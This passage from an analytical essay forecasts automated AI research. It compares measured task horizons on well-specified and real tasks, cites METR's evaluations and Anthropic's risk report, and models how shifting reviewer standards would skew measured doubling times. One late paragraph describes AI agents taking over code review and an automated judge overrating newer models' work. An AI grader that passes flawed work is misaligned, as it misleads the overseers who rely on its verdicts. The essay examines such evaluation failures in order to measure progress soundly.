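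Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself without human researchers. Less than two weeks later, Naam argued that the same scenario overstates by a factor of more than 100 the length of real tasks AI can do. Both can be right about their evidence, because Mowshowitz mainly discusses progress on well-specified tasks and Naam discusses success on real ones.

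A well-specified task has clear criteria for completion. This excludes deciding which experiment is worth running, noticing that the instructions specify the wrong thing, and meeting unwritten standards. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included some work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the gap is large, but a score of zero doesn't indicate whether models are getting closer to producing a useful evaluation.

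If the rate of progress doubled only on well-specified tasks, the gap between the two horizons would widen fast. Suppose both had been doubling every four months, and the tests-only horizon now doubles every two while the stricter one continues at the old rate. The ratio between them would then double every four months and grow eightfold in a year. The tests-only horizon would grow from 50 minutes to 167 hours in 15 months, while the stricter one would take 41 months to reach the same length from 8 minutes.

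Tasks that are hard to specify would also limit how much automating the other tasks could speed up research. In Kwa's simpler model, if well-specified work made up 80% of the total and AI automated all of it, research labour would become at most five times as productive. Making it a hundred times as productive would require automating almost all of the remaining 20%.

However, METR's findings also suggest that the two kinds of work are not completely separate. If AI is causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic, its output must be good enough for researchers to use, at least with supervision. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's decisions already depend on estimates like these. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 2026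 had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Acceptance standards that change

Every calculation so far assumes that reviewers will judge work in 2029 as they do now. If their standards change, a horizon based on their verdicts will grow at a different rate from the agents' ability.

Changing standards could substantially alter the measured doubling time. In the ratings by Mertens and colleagues, one point on the quality scale corresponded to about 0.45 in the log-odds of success. Suppose agents improved steadily, with a six-month doubling time under a fixed standard and a slope of 0.86. If reviewers relaxed their standards by one point each year, the measured horizon would double every 4.4 months. If they tightened their standards by one point each year, it would double every 9.6 months.

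Faster coding gives reviewers a reason to relax their standards. When a feature takes a week to write, a team wants to keep it, so reviewers care about how easy it will be to maintain. If an agent can write it in an hour, the team may build five versions and throw four away, and each version only has to work well enough for a trial. In a discussion of a LessWrong post by Kwa about productivity at Anthropic, one commenter described something like this, saying that faster coding lets them test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. Acceptance rates could rise in such a team without any improvement in the agents or a matching rise in useful results.

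Agents could also take over more of the review. Merge decisions would then become another kind of automated grading, with the same risk of false passes. If the reviewing agents overrated newer models' work, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did, forecasts would predict progress that is too fast.

Researchers could detect changes in reviewers' standards by including the same old patches in every round of review. The maintainers in METR's first study accepted 68% of the golden patches. If a later group accepted 85% of the same patches, the standard would probably have become more lenient, and METR could adjust the agents' results. Including old patches written by agents would also help, since reviewers might change their minds about agents' code in particular.

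Whether to make the adjustment depends on the forecast. Estimating how fast agents are improving requires a fixed standard, but a forecast of when companies will let agents work without review should use the standard companies will have at the time, even if they stop reviewing partly because they have lowered that standard.
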